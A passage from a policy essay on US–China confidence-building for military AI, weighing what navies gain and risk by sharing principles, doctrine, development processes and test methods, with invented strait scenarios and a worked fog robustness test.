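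Even honest statements are hard to believe when other states can't check them. In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), the transcript of a panel, Horowitz guessed that some audiences "just don't believe the U.S." when it says it isn't developing autonomous weapons. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the dialogue and incident channel Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 have no verification mechanism. Unless the two governments add one, either could give false assurances there as easily as honest ones.

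Evidence that is hard to fake may also be bad news. GAO's staffing figures are credible because an American auditor has little reason to invent American failings. A Chinese planner who reads them will probably conclude that US weapons now get less scrutiny, in which case the second premise fails.

Evidence that a rival tests carefully can still intensify the race if it also shows the rival's progress. Probasco and colleagues found that China was prototyping quickly, not that it was skipping tests, and they still concluded that US leaders should speed up acquisition (along with "responsible AI adoption"). In the strait, B might show A its logs to prove how carefully it tests, and A might learn from them that B's detector finds 95 percent of warships when its own finds 85.5 percent. A would then be alarmed by B's lead, even if it was reassured about B's care. B would do better to show how many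 trials it ran, under what conditions and who could have stopped the release, and leave out the scores.

### Commitment

Public commitments work through domestic politics. If a navy publicly accepts a shared standard, an official who wants to skip a test has to break a known promise. For this to deter the official, the standard must be exact enough for people to tell when it has been broken, and someone outside the programme must be able to see the breach and cause political trouble over it. That trouble must also outweigh the advantage of fielding early. CNAS makes a milder argument, that officials who favour testing can cite public statements in support.

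The shrinking of the US testing office is a useful case, although it involved no foreign agreement. GAO counted the lost posts because a Senate committee had asked for a review, and Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter about that review in August. This visibility and political attention didn't prevent the cut, and by January 2026 only 15 of the 59 lost posts had been restored.

Legal requirements might prevent more cuts to safety than embarrassment would. The Pentagon's waiver board can't set aside requirements that Congress has written into statute, so a shared test standard would bind the US military much more tightly if Congress adopted it. GAO has already asked whether the testing office needs an explicit duty to oversee fast-track programmes. In China, the pressure would have to come mainly from inside the party and the military. A Chinese test officer could quote Xi's remark,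 but outsiders can't easily see whether anyone faces consequences for ignoring it.

A government can also sign a standard that it means to ignore. CNAS warns that hollow statements damage a state's credibility and the norm itself, but that damage occurs only if the state is caught. A country that holds back because it trusts a code of conduct is exposed if its rival cheats. Horowitz and Scharre think democracies may be at more risk, since they are more likely to keep to what they sign.

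Principles and evaluation methods (levels 1 and 3) strengthen a commitment most when a standard combines them. Nobody can catch a navy breaking a promise to "test our systems rigorously", but if it promises to score every new version on ships without a wake before that version goes to sea, sending out an unscored version would clearly break the promise. Publishing who must sign off on a release (level 2) also helps, because critics then know whom to ask. Tools, data and visits add less, since the legislators and journalists who might object will rarely see them.

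### Weighing the gain against the leak

Navy A still has to weigh these benefits against what it might leak. The numbers in this example are invented. B's drones have a 2 percent chance each year of an accident that would cause A a loss of 100 units. A can share a test method, test data, or nothing.

| | Share nothing | Share a test method | Share test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an accident | 2% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
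| Expected accident cost to A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Gain from sharing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Possible leak | None | 5% chance of losing 4 units | 30% chance of losing 10 units |
| Expected cost of the leak | 0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Net result for A | 0 | +0.3 | −2.2 |

Sharing the data would make B's drones safer than sharing the method would, but A should still withhold the data. This holds even if the data would prevent every accident B might have, because that would save only 2 units a year, while the expected loss from a leak is 3 units.

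If a collision could start a war, A might count it as a loss of 400 units instead of 100. Sharing the data would then be slightly better than sharing nothing, since the two are equally good at a loss of 375. But sharing the method also becomes more valuable as accidents get worse, and sharing the data is better than sharing the method only when the loss from an accident exceeds about 933 units.

A could instead try to make the data less revealing, for example by sending old images from a scrapped camera. At the original accident cost, sharing the data breaks even if the chance of a leak falls from 30 percent to 8 percent, and is better than sharing the method if the chance falls below 5 percent. This assumes that old images are as useful to B's testers as new ones, which they may not be.

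The table compares one year's gain with the loss from a leak, but a leak may happen only once while the gain recurs every year. If so, sharing the test data produces a net gain by the end of the fourth year, and a larger one than sharing the method by the end of the tenth. Few recognition models will stay in service unchanged for that long, and each retraining makes the old test data less useful.

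The case for sharing the method is also fragile. If B keeps part of the savings and its accident risk falls only to 1.8 percent, the gain shrinks to 0.2 and A only breaks even. As with the anchored trawlers, success also transfers capability, but the table includes only an unlucky leak that is separate from the gain. If the transfer that comes with success harms A by more than 0.3 units on top of that leak, A should keep the method to itself.

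## Principles, policy documents and doctrine briefings

Statements of how governments intend to use military AI are one kind of safety work they already share fairly freely. A principle sets out what a government considers right in general, such as keeping people in control of weapons. In a policy directive, a government tells its own staff what they must do and who has to approve it. Doctrine is what a force teaches its officers about how to fight, including when and why they would use a weapon.

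In the strait, Navy B would learn little from Navy A's principle of human control, except that A wants to look careful. B would learn where a person steps in if it read A's directive that an operator must confirm every "warship" label. A's doctrine might call for drones to sail ahead of the fleet, find B's ships and follow them until a crewed ship arrives. A captain in Navy B who knew this would be less likely to mistake a drone following his ship for the start of an attack. He would also know that A's fleet was probably on its way.

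### Human control, from 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the best-known US–Chinese principle on military AI, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (as quoted by Lonergan). It covers only that decision, so AI could still do everything that leads up to it, such as sorting satellite images, warning of a launch or recommending a response. A president with five minutes to decide whether to act on a high-confidence AI warning would still meet the statement's requirement for human control. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who called the principle an important point of convergence, even though both countries show signs of building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

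For more than a year the two governments did little with it. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Xi met Donald Trump in South Korea in October 2025, but according to a commentary from CNAS (2026), the leaders did not discuss it in depth and no further talks had followed by May 2026. The commentary urged Trump to reaffirm human control and to let working-level experts discuss AI in nuclear operations.

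The principle later reappeared in a broader and vaguer form. After Xi visited the White House in September 2026, Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported him as saying that the two sides should "maintain human control over AI technologies" (*Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action*, 2026). This echoes the 2024 statement but drops the reference to nuclear weapons, so it could apply to chatbots as well as missiles. Lonergan points out that Chinese leaders see AI as a risk to the party's rule as well as to international security. "Human control" may therefore have a domestic meaning for them that American negotiators don't have in mind.

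The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention military decisions. Neither side has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

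Even Bessent's version contains two different rules, one covering any military decision and the other covering only major actions. A drone that decides by itself to follow a trawler breaks the first rule but not the second, so an officer in Navy B couldn't tell from this version what to expect from A's drones.

China's older statements leave similar room. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, which Lonergan also quotes, China warned of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and of damage to the global strategic balance. The paper shows what Chinese officials say they fear, but it doesn't commit China to giving anything up. A defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, came closer to a rule in March 2026. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reported his statement that people must control "all relevant weapon systems", though China decides which systems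 are relevant.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The United States has published a more specific document, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and that senior officials review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* presents the update as a sign of the department's commitment to being a "transparent global leader" in this area, so the department meant other countries to read the directive.

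The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to switch on a missile defence system, which then fires by itself. Yet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a June 2026 Pentagon statement that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", a phrase that usually means a person approves each action. A rival who relied on that statement would expect more human involvement than the rules require.

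The directive is also due to change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a rapid update. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter what would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update is a chance to tighten the definitions, because different groups still use "autonomous weapons" to mean different things. Tech Jacks Solutions, a blog for contractors, expected the new text by about 3 September, but the department doesn't appear to have published it by early December.

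For now, Chinese planners are reading a directive that the president has ordered the Pentagon to revise, and they can't tell how much of it will remain. Congress could make some rules more durable. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer. Those provisions are still far from becoming law.

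### One phrase with two meanings

The most direct attempt to make "human control" more exact is *Advancing human control of military AI*, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published in September 2026, shortly before the White House summit. Its proposals are by Melanie Sisson, an American researcher at Brookings, and Tianjiao Jiang, a Chinese researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai. Both take part in a track-two dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

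Sisson proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might not know whether the attack was ordered. Jiang would ban AI from deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems by itself, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", warning that both countries could otherwise use the same words to justify very different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, according to AsiaOne.

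The dialogue's history suggests that a shared definition will be hard to reach. Its American and Chinese teams decided to write parallel glossaries so that each could see what the other meant. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) has since gained ten more terms. But Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that the teams had not agreed on a common glossary, and that "meaningful human control", which the Chinese side had begun to define, was missing from the American terms. Officials would probably take longer to agree than these unofficial experts, who have met for years and have few secrets to protect.

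Parallel glossaries are still useful. If A's officers know that B's "control" includes the power to recall a drone after launch, they won't assume it means approval of each approach.

States may find it easier to agree on functions than on a phrase. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the dialogue, distinguishes three arrangements. Roughly, a human "in the loop" approves each action, one "on the loop" watches and can intervene, and one "out of the loop" does neither. He thinks nuclear command and the identification of targets for lethal attacks need a human in or on the loop, while some surveillance and logistics could eventually run without constant human control. Two navies could go through a drone's functions and say which arrangement applies to each. Sun also warns that a person who is officially in the loop often just gives formal approval, with little chance to intervene.

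In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, responds to Sisson by suggesting a mutual pledge that fits the situation in the strait almost exactly. In routine peacetime encounters, such as one ship shadowing another, no platform would use a weapon unless a person had authorised it. He also suggests that the two countries promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications.

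These proposals mostly concern who may act and barely address how well a system works. A navy could follow all of them and still send its drones to sea without checking whether they can detect an anchored trawler, so a drone could hit one even with its operator in full control.

### The Vienna doctrine seminars

An officer who wants to know what a phrase in another country's policy means needs to be able to ask someone. European armed forces arranged this at the end of the Cold War, through a seminar on military doctrine in Vienna from 16 January to 5 February 1990. It was held by the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which included NATO, Warsaw Pact and neutral countries. The seminar covered how doctrine related to the posture, structure and activities of conventional forces, which in practice meant that countries explained why they had their forces, why they kept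 them where they did and what their exercises were for.

Governments sent their most senior soldiers. President George H. W. Bush asked General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to give the first American presentation. Marlin Fitzwater, the White House press secretary, called Powell's presence evidence of a commitment to "openness and dialog among nations". Not all the chiefs seem to have stayed long. Headlines collected by JPRS (1990), a US government translation service, show that Turkey's chief of staff left for Vienna on 17 January and was home by the 20th. More junior officers presumably handled much of the remaining two weeks.

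Listeners at the Vienna seminar could compare a general's statements with forces that other countries could see and count. If he described his army as purely defensive, someone could ask why it kept so much bridge-building equipment near the border. The participants found the discussions encouraging enough to plan a second seminar for 1991. The agreement that recorded this plan also contained new confidence-building measures, including a yearly exchange of information about forces, which meant that states did not have to rely on the speeches alone.

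The seminars continued for decades under the CSCE's successor, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), but became shorter and more crowded. About 350 people from 54 countries, including more than 30 chiefs of staff, met for three days in January 1998, according to the OSCE's *Seminar on defence policies and military doctrines concludes in Vienna* (1998). The OSCE agenda for May 2011 included a three-hour session on changes in doctrine and technology, including the Internet. A moderator introduced the session, keynote speakers followed, and then a panel took questions and comments from the floor. If the speeches took half the time, more than fifty delegations would have had under two minutes each, enough for a prepared remark but hardly for a follow-up question.

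The purpose changed as well. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, which removed the main reason for asking whether the other side planned to attack. OSCE's *Seminar on Military Doctrine promotes transparency, openness* reports that a speaker at a seminar some years after the 2001 one valued shared doctrine because national forces need it to work together in multinational operations. That is a good reason for partners to compare doctrine, but rivals need something else from it. The speakers' authority may have weakened too. Powell spoke in 1990 on behalf of the United States, whereas the Austrian Ministry of Defence's compendium on a 2017 doctrine dialogue carried the standard disclaimer that its contents were the authors' own views.

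By then the rivalry had returned. Austria hosted extra seminars in 2017 and 2019, and at a later one its chief of defence staff, General Robert Brieger, spoke of rising tensions between states, according to the OSCE. Russia still launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A briefing can correct a mistaken fear of attack but can't stop a government that has decided to invade. The OSCE's press releases record who attended and what they said, but give little sign of whether anyone changed plans afterwards, so the case for the seminars rests more on reasoning than on measured results.

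### What a briefing on military AI would cover

Suppose the two navies copied the format on a small scale, with each answering the same questions and then taking follow-ups. The answers here are invented.

| Question | An answer too vague to help | A useful answer from Navy A | How Navy B could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may authorise use? | "Responsible commanders" | A ship's captain may send a drone to follow a vessel, but only the fleet commander may let it fire | Cut the fleet commander's communications |
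| Which functions stay with people? | "Humans remain in control" | The drone labels vessels and keeps clear of them by itself, but an operator must confirm a "warship" label before it approaches | Send so many ships that the operators can't keep up |
| When does A withdraw a system? | "If it proves unsafe" | A drone turns for home after ten minutes without contact, and A recalls a model after it has approached two wrong ships | Jam the link for ten minutes, or stage two mix-ups to clear the strait |

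Like other policy documents, these answers transfer almost no capability, but they do reveal intended uses and thresholds. The third row is the most dangerous because B could learn from it how to get rid of A's drones. A can avoid much of this by describing what B would see anyway and leaving out the numbers. For example, B's captains need to know that a drone turns for home when it loses contact, so that they don't mistake the sudden turn for an attack, but they don't need to know that it waits ten minutes first.

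The follow-up questions would be more useful than the presentations. B might ask how long an operator has to confirm a label and how many drones that operator watches at once. The answers would help distinguish real control from the formal approval that worries Sun. But questions also reveal information about the side asking them. If B's officers keep asking how A's drones behave at night, A may wonder whether B is planning night operations. Exchanging written questions in advance would let both sides vet them.

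The right people would have to attend. China's foreign ministry handles AI through its arms control department, while in the US the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for it, as AsiaOne notes. A diplomat from either country could state a principle, but would probably need a naval officer to explain what a drone does when its communications link fails.

An AI briefing would also lack the check that made the Vienna talks useful. Tanks are easy to count, but Kahl points out that it is extremely difficult to tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that doesn't. Outsiders would find it even harder to see whether an operator had confirmed a label. B would therefore have to take more of A's account on trust than the generals did in 1990.

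Suppose B believes A's promise that a person approves every shot. If one of A's drones malfunctions and fires on one of B's ships, B will conclude that somebody ordered it. The promise makes a real accident harder to explain, unless A has also told B how its drones can fail and has a way to report an accident quickly, such as the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September.

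### Are such statements cheap talk?

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing to send it and isn't bound by it, and the receiver can't check it. The objection to principles and doctrine briefings is that they are mostly cheap talk, and that a promise of human control proves no more than an assurance about testing given without evidence.

That is largely right about promises of restraint, which a navy may have good reason to fake, but it is wrong about statements that help both sides avoid something neither wants. If A announces that its drones turn to starboard when they meet another vessel head-on, B's drones can do the same and the two will pass safely. B can believe this statement without proof, because A's own drone would be in the collision if A lied. The lost-contact rule is similar, at least in peacetime, since A doesn't want B to shoot at a drone that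 is only going home. The two navies would do well to start with such rules.

Defenders of public commitments argue that even a promise of restraint, which may prove nothing when a government makes it, gives others a standard for judging what the government does later. Gallego used the existing directive this way when he asked about the risks of weakening it. Jiang Bin, a Chinese spokesman, invoked human control when a reporter asked about American demands that AI companies allow the military unrestricted use of their technology. Neither man needed a treaty to do so. But Gallego's letter didn't stop the update, and Jiang's criticism probably didn't worry the Pentagon much.

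Governments sometimes act as though signing a statement of principles has consequences. The United States and China both declined to join a declaration at a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. They may have expected someone to hold them to the text, or they may simply have disliked it or the forum.

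Kahl's pledge would be hard to hold a navy to, because B's captain can't see whether an operator in A's headquarters authorised a shot. If A instead promised to keep its drones at least 500 metres from any crewed warship in peacetime, the captain could check by radar.

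## Development processes and evaluation methods

A captain can use radar to check whether a drone keeps its distance, but not whether anyone tested it properly before it sailed. Navy A could tell him more by describing its development process (level 2), which sets out who must do what before a drone goes to sea, or its evaluation methods (level 3), which set out how to measure a particular property of the drone.

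A navy can have a good development process and poor evaluation methods, or the reverse. Suppose A's rules require three officers to approve every new recognition model, and all three look only at its average score. The process is strict, but none of the officers will notice that the model misses vessels without a wake. Or A's engineers may have an excellent test for such vessels but skip it in a busy month because no rule requires it.

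### What each step of a process reveals

Hazard analysis usually comes early. Engineers list the ways a system could do harm, judge how severe and how likely each one is, and decide what to do about it. An entry for A's drone might list a collision with an anchored trawler at night, its cause (a model that misses hulls without a wake), and the remedy (a backup radar). A can describe this procedure at almost no risk, but B could learn from the finished list where A's drones are weak. B could even infer A's tolerance for risk from the severity scale. If A puts the loss of a drone in the lowest class, B can expect A to send drones where it wouldn't send a crewed ship.

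In a legal review, lawyers check whether a force could use a weapon within the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks on civilians. They depend on testers, because they can't judge whether an armed drone will spare fishing boats without knowing how often it mistakes them for warships. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* treats rigorous testing and legal review as parts of one obligation that a state must meet before it deploys an AI-enabled weapon. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, argues that testing can help US forces use AI lawfully. A could safely tell B at what stage its lawyers review a drone and whether a software update requires another review. The lawyers' questions about a particular drone are more sensitive, since a lawyer would be unlikely to ask whether it may fire on ships at anchor unless someone planned to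 use it that way.

The process must also say how much testing is enough. Suppose A requires 300 trial runs in a row without a collision before a drone may approach crewed vessels. If a drone had a 1 percent chance of colliding on each run, its chance of passing would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

Passing therefore shows only that a drone very probably has fewer than one collision per hundred runs on average. B now knows roughly how much risk A accepts. If B also knows that A's only test range has room for five runs a day, it can work out that the trials take at least sixty days and that the range is a bottleneck. If A withheld the number and said only that it tests more where people could die, B couldn't tell a demanding rule from a lax one and would have little reason to feel reassured.

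An account of the release decision covers who decides, what evidence they must see and who can stop them. The exceptions to these rules are the sensitive part. If A's fleet commanders may waive a failed test in a crisis, B should expect poorly tested drones when an accident would be most dangerous. B would want to know about such a waiver, but A would probably prefer not to disclose it.

Outsiders can learn a lot from ordinary descriptions of how a military works. CSET's study of the obstacles facing Chinese military AI drew on 59 Chinese-language journal articles that officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. The writers were presumably addressing one another, but American analysts were still able to compile a list of problems from the articles.

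Finally, the process has to specify when to test again. The triggers, such as a retrained model, a new camera or a move to different waters, are fairly safe to share. Intervals are riskier, as in the earlier example of full tests on every fourth version, and A may not have settled on one. The Federation of American Scientists memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* points out that experts haven't agreed how often to re-evaluate a model in service, and recommends that the Pentagon study the question.

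### Writing down a robustness test

A robustness test measures how well a system keeps working as conditions get worse. FAS suggests several things that a military benchmark could measure, including correct identification in satellite images, loss of performance under stress, susceptibility to manipulation, and delay when a decision is urgent. These are still only topics. Before Navy B could run A's fog test on its own model, A would have to write down every choice that might change the result. An invented version could go like this:

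1. Collect clear-weather images of 200 warships and 800 other vessels, and note how far away each one was.
2. Add artificial fog to every image at three strengths.
3. Run the same model on the clear and the foggy images, without retraining it.
4. Count a warship as found if the model labels it "warship" and draws a box that mostly overlaps the ship.
5. Calculate recall and precision at each strength, separately for vessels with and without a wake.
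6. Repeat the test on some photographs taken in real fog, to check that artificial fog causes the same mistakes.

The second step needs a formula, or else two teams will make different fog. A common one treats each point of a foggy image as a mixture of the light from the object and the light of the fog:

I = J × t + L × (1 − t)

Here J is the brightness of the point in clear air, L is the brightness of the fog, and t is the share of the object's light that gets through. That share shrinks with the distance d and grows with the visibility V, roughly as t = e^(−3.9d/V). For a ship one kilometre away, t is about 0.61, 0.38 and 0.14 at visibilities of eight, four and two kilometres.

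Suppose A's model finds 171 of the 200 warships in clear air, then 163, 142 and 88 as the fog thickens. Its recall falls by about half, from 0.855 in clear air to 0.44 in the thickest fog. Precision matters as well, because a model that labelled every smudge a warship would have perfect recall.

A can give B nearly all of this method without giving away a single result.

| Part of the test | What A could share | What A might hold back |
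|---|---|---|
| Images | The mix of ship types, and the share without a wake | The images, which show A's cameras and harbours |
| Fog | The formula and the three values of t | The distances and visibilities, which suggest how far away A's drones identify ships |
| Scoring | The rule for counting a ship as found, and the split by wake | Nothing |
| Sample size | A recommended minimum | The number A uses |
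| Pass mark | That one exists, and who set it | The figure |
| Results | At most, that A ran the test | The scores |

The fog row shows how a small change in wording can keep A from revealing the range at which its drones must work. A nearby ship in thick fog and a distant one in thin fog can have the same t, so B can reproduce the fog without learning that range.

Disclosing the sample size carries some risk, because if B knows how many ships A uses, it can estimate how large a fault A might overlook. A recall of 0.855 measured on 200 ships is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, and on 800 ships by about two and a half.

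Even if A withholds its test results, sharing the method can still improve B's weapons. B's engineers could use the same formula to add fog to their training images, and their drones would get better at finding A's warships in bad weather. A gives up little here because the formula is widely known. A test that A's engineers invented would be more useful to B, both for safety and for fighting.

The operator needs testing too. According to FAS, expert test pilots in a US programme on autonomous air combat often overrode the system too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. A test of human supervision should therefore count needless interventions as well as missed ones. A state could explain how to count both without revealing its own operators' results.

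### Twenty-two practices

Experts in unofficial talks have made more progress on processes than on methods. In December 2024, after nearly two years of discussion and revision, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts in a track-two dialogue between academics completed a white paper on testing military AI. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the work. Earlier meetings had also included former officials, with backgrounds ranging from intelligence to computer science, and an international delegation with members from Russia. The organisers wanted to find out whether experts from the different delegations could agree on testing practices.

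The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, contains 22 practices in three groups. The first ten concern design and development. Test data should come from conditions as close as possible to those the system will face, with synthetic data to fill the gaps, because armed forces can rarely photograph all the enemy equipment they want. Test plans should specify when simulation will replace real trials and how testers will check the simulation. Testers should find out how far human operators can supervise the system under operational conditions. Systems should be tested before and after fielding, and before each move to a different environment, until the system is retired, although later rounds may be less thorough than the first.

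The paper recommends five practices for deployment. Tests should cover the whole system and its connections to older equipment, as well as its parts. Planners should repeat the hazard analysis when the system's surroundings change significantly, and identify possible catastrophic errors in advance, especially in strategic command and control. Red teams should attack the logic of the design. Systems that keep learning in service need special care because they may end up operating in a state that nobody has tested.

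The last seven practices cover standards, incidents and confidence-building. Governments should use civilian standards where they can, share lessons from developing and fielding military AI, and consider rules for investigating serious incidents. They should also consider which practices could form the basis of a legally or politically binding instrument. The final practice is to apply the precautionary principle, which here means that states with little experience of military AI should go slowly where its effects are disputed or unknown.

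One practice asks states to think about publishing, where national security allows:

- documentation standards, policy and doctrine for designing military systems that use AI
- the criteria that decide how rigorous the tests must be, and how to reduce risk in safety-critical components
- the criteria for judging how severe a possible accident would be
- standards and procedures for legal review
- the processes for including AI risk in the assessment of a whole system

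This list is fairly ambitious for level 2. The criteria for rigour and severity would be the hardest to release, because a rival could use them to estimate a state's tolerance for risk, as it could with the 300 trial runs.

The white paper contains no test data, names no weapon, and gives no error rates, pass marks, sample sizes, re-testing intervals or tests that another team could run. On generative AI, it says that errors in critical systems must stay within "negligible limits", which testers must specify, but it doesn't suggest any. It describes processes, so an opponent could learn almost nothing from it about anybody's weapons. The experts ask for attention to edge cases, but a team could follow all 22 practices and still miss the anchored trawler if it had never thought about wakes.

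### From principles to practice

American participants' accounts suggest that even this much was hard to agree on. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* reports on a round in May 2024 at which the American side hoped to finalise its proposed testing standards. The round was very probably part of the work that produced the white paper seven months later. The Americans included Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who spoke anonymously.

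The former official said that the Chinese participants tended to start from broad principles, and that the Americans used role-play to show why principles weren't enough. In one exercise, involving the imaginary countries Green-Land and Blue-Land, a faulty algorithm caused one country's weapon to kill a pilot from the other. Participants quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness. The official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", though the Chinese participants may remember the exercise differently. The same reasoning applies to the strait, where Navy A would need to have built a record of careful testing before any collision.

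Shanahan recalled that the American and Chinese sides misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until both wrote down their definitions. Where Americans said "system", the Chinese might use a term that translated as "platform". Such a difference could affect a test, because testing the platform may cover only the drone, while testing the system would also include the radio link and the operator.

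The two sides then argued about acceptable error rates. A Chinese official, possibly joking, proposed a "75% safety level". The startled Americans asked whether he accepted a 25% risk of an accident, and he asked whether that would mean one dead American.

Even if everyone had stayed calm, a percentage would have settled little without a unit. Suppose a drone has a 1 percent chance of an accident each time it meets another vessel, and meets 40 vessels on a patrol. The chance of at least one accident on the patrol is:

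1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33

So a drone that is 99 percent safe per encounter is only 67 percent safe per patrol. If the Chinese official meant patrols, that is worse than the proposal that shocked the Americans. Two navies could agree on what counts as an accident, and agree to count accidents per encounter, without revealing their own rates. That would count as a modest exchange at level 3. The white paper does not include such a unit for counting accidents.

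The participants know that their governments are listening. The former official assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, and didn't mind, because the message would travel faster through Chinese intelligence. The Americans met Pentagon officials before the Thailand round and planned to report back afterwards. Because participants should expect the other government to hear whatever they say, they can't discuss anything secret, but unofficial experts can use the meetings to reach officials who won't meet them.

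### Memos, games and glossaries

The track-two dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University held 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The dialogue covers AI and national security in general, but some of its early work directly addressed the fear that leads militaries to cut tests.

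Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue, described that work in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public event. Before the first rounds, each side wrote memos on how it understood various topics, including how AI fails. Meserole worried that if each country believed the other didn't understand these failures and was neglecting safeguards, each would have a reason to neglect its own. The memos undermined that belief by showing that experts on both sides knew the problems.

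This puts only the first half of the reassurance argument into practice. A memo can show that Chinese experts understand why a ship detector might fail, but not that the Chinese navy tests for that failure. Meserole thought the memos had helped answer people who wanted to rush unfinished military AI into service, but he gave no example of a decision that changed.

The dialogue also used war games. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the American scenarios, wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, and at some meetings Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Each side also proposed scenarios. Schneider said the differences between the two sets showed a lot about where each side saw the greatest dangers. Knowing this helps prevent misunderstandings, but it is also a kind of intelligence, which the experts revealed through their choice of topics.

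Work on the parallel glossaries has moved on to risk. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), reports that the two sides proposed 20 risk-related terms at a round in Munich in February 2025 and that each defined nine of them. The American glossary still has no separate entry for test and evaluation, although other entries depend on it. It does define "meaningful human control", although Modern Diplomacy reported that the term was missing. Brookings's definition requires the weapon to be "designed and tested" for effective control. In the Chinese entry on "loss of control", from CISS, control requires the ability to test and evaluate something clearly and accurately.

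Experts in both countries think that control depends on testing, so "tested" is an obvious word to define next. One side might consider a system tested after a successful simulation, while the other might insist on trials at sea.

The dialogue's members differ about how much more the two countries should share. Colin Kahl, in his response to Sisson, proposes that they exchange testing principles and process documents, but not code, for AI in surveillance, command and control, and weapons. He warns that the openness needed to build confidence could create real or perceived vulnerabilities and fears of espionage. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as safety principles and best practices. Sun Chenghao suggests keeping detailed logs that separate errors engineers can explain from those they can't. Each country could keep such logs at home and share only the categories.

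Two Chinese scholars give different advice in the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues. Qi Haotian suggests that the countries might one day try "limited and localized sharing of testing and validation practices" to make misjudgement less likely. Sun would rather deepen the principles the countries already share on military AI than rush into military talks or technical cooperation. Both write under their own names, so neither view is necessarily the Chinese government's.

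### A Chinese and European scenario at sea

CISS also held four dialogues with European experts in 2024 and 2025, with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. One of the two main scenarios closely resembled the strait. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a military decision-support system that misidentifies civilian vessels. Participants worried about gaps and biases in the training data, and about the lack of a standard way for agencies and countries to communicate after such a mistake.

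They recommended building confidence in phases, starting with technical problems such as bias and reliability, and sharing information so that countries could respond to incidents and serious vulnerabilities in time. The published summary includes no method for testing a system for the error in the scenario. The wake test or the fog test would have been a natural follow-up, since each side could have run either one on its own.

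The summary also recommends inviting representatives of defence and foreign policy institutions as observers, which suggests that they had played little part until then. This limits what such a dialogue can change, because the people who decide how long to test a weapon weren't present. CISS does have some access to government through its research for several Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry, but its description of that work doesn't mention the defence ministry.

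### Influence on governments

Participants in track-two talks credit them with two official successes. One participant told DefenseScoop that without the talks, AI would probably not have been among the results of the November 2023 Biden-Xi summit, because officials first had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. This is plausible, but the claim comes from a participant, and officials may have had other reasons to discuss AI in the year after ChatGPT appeared.

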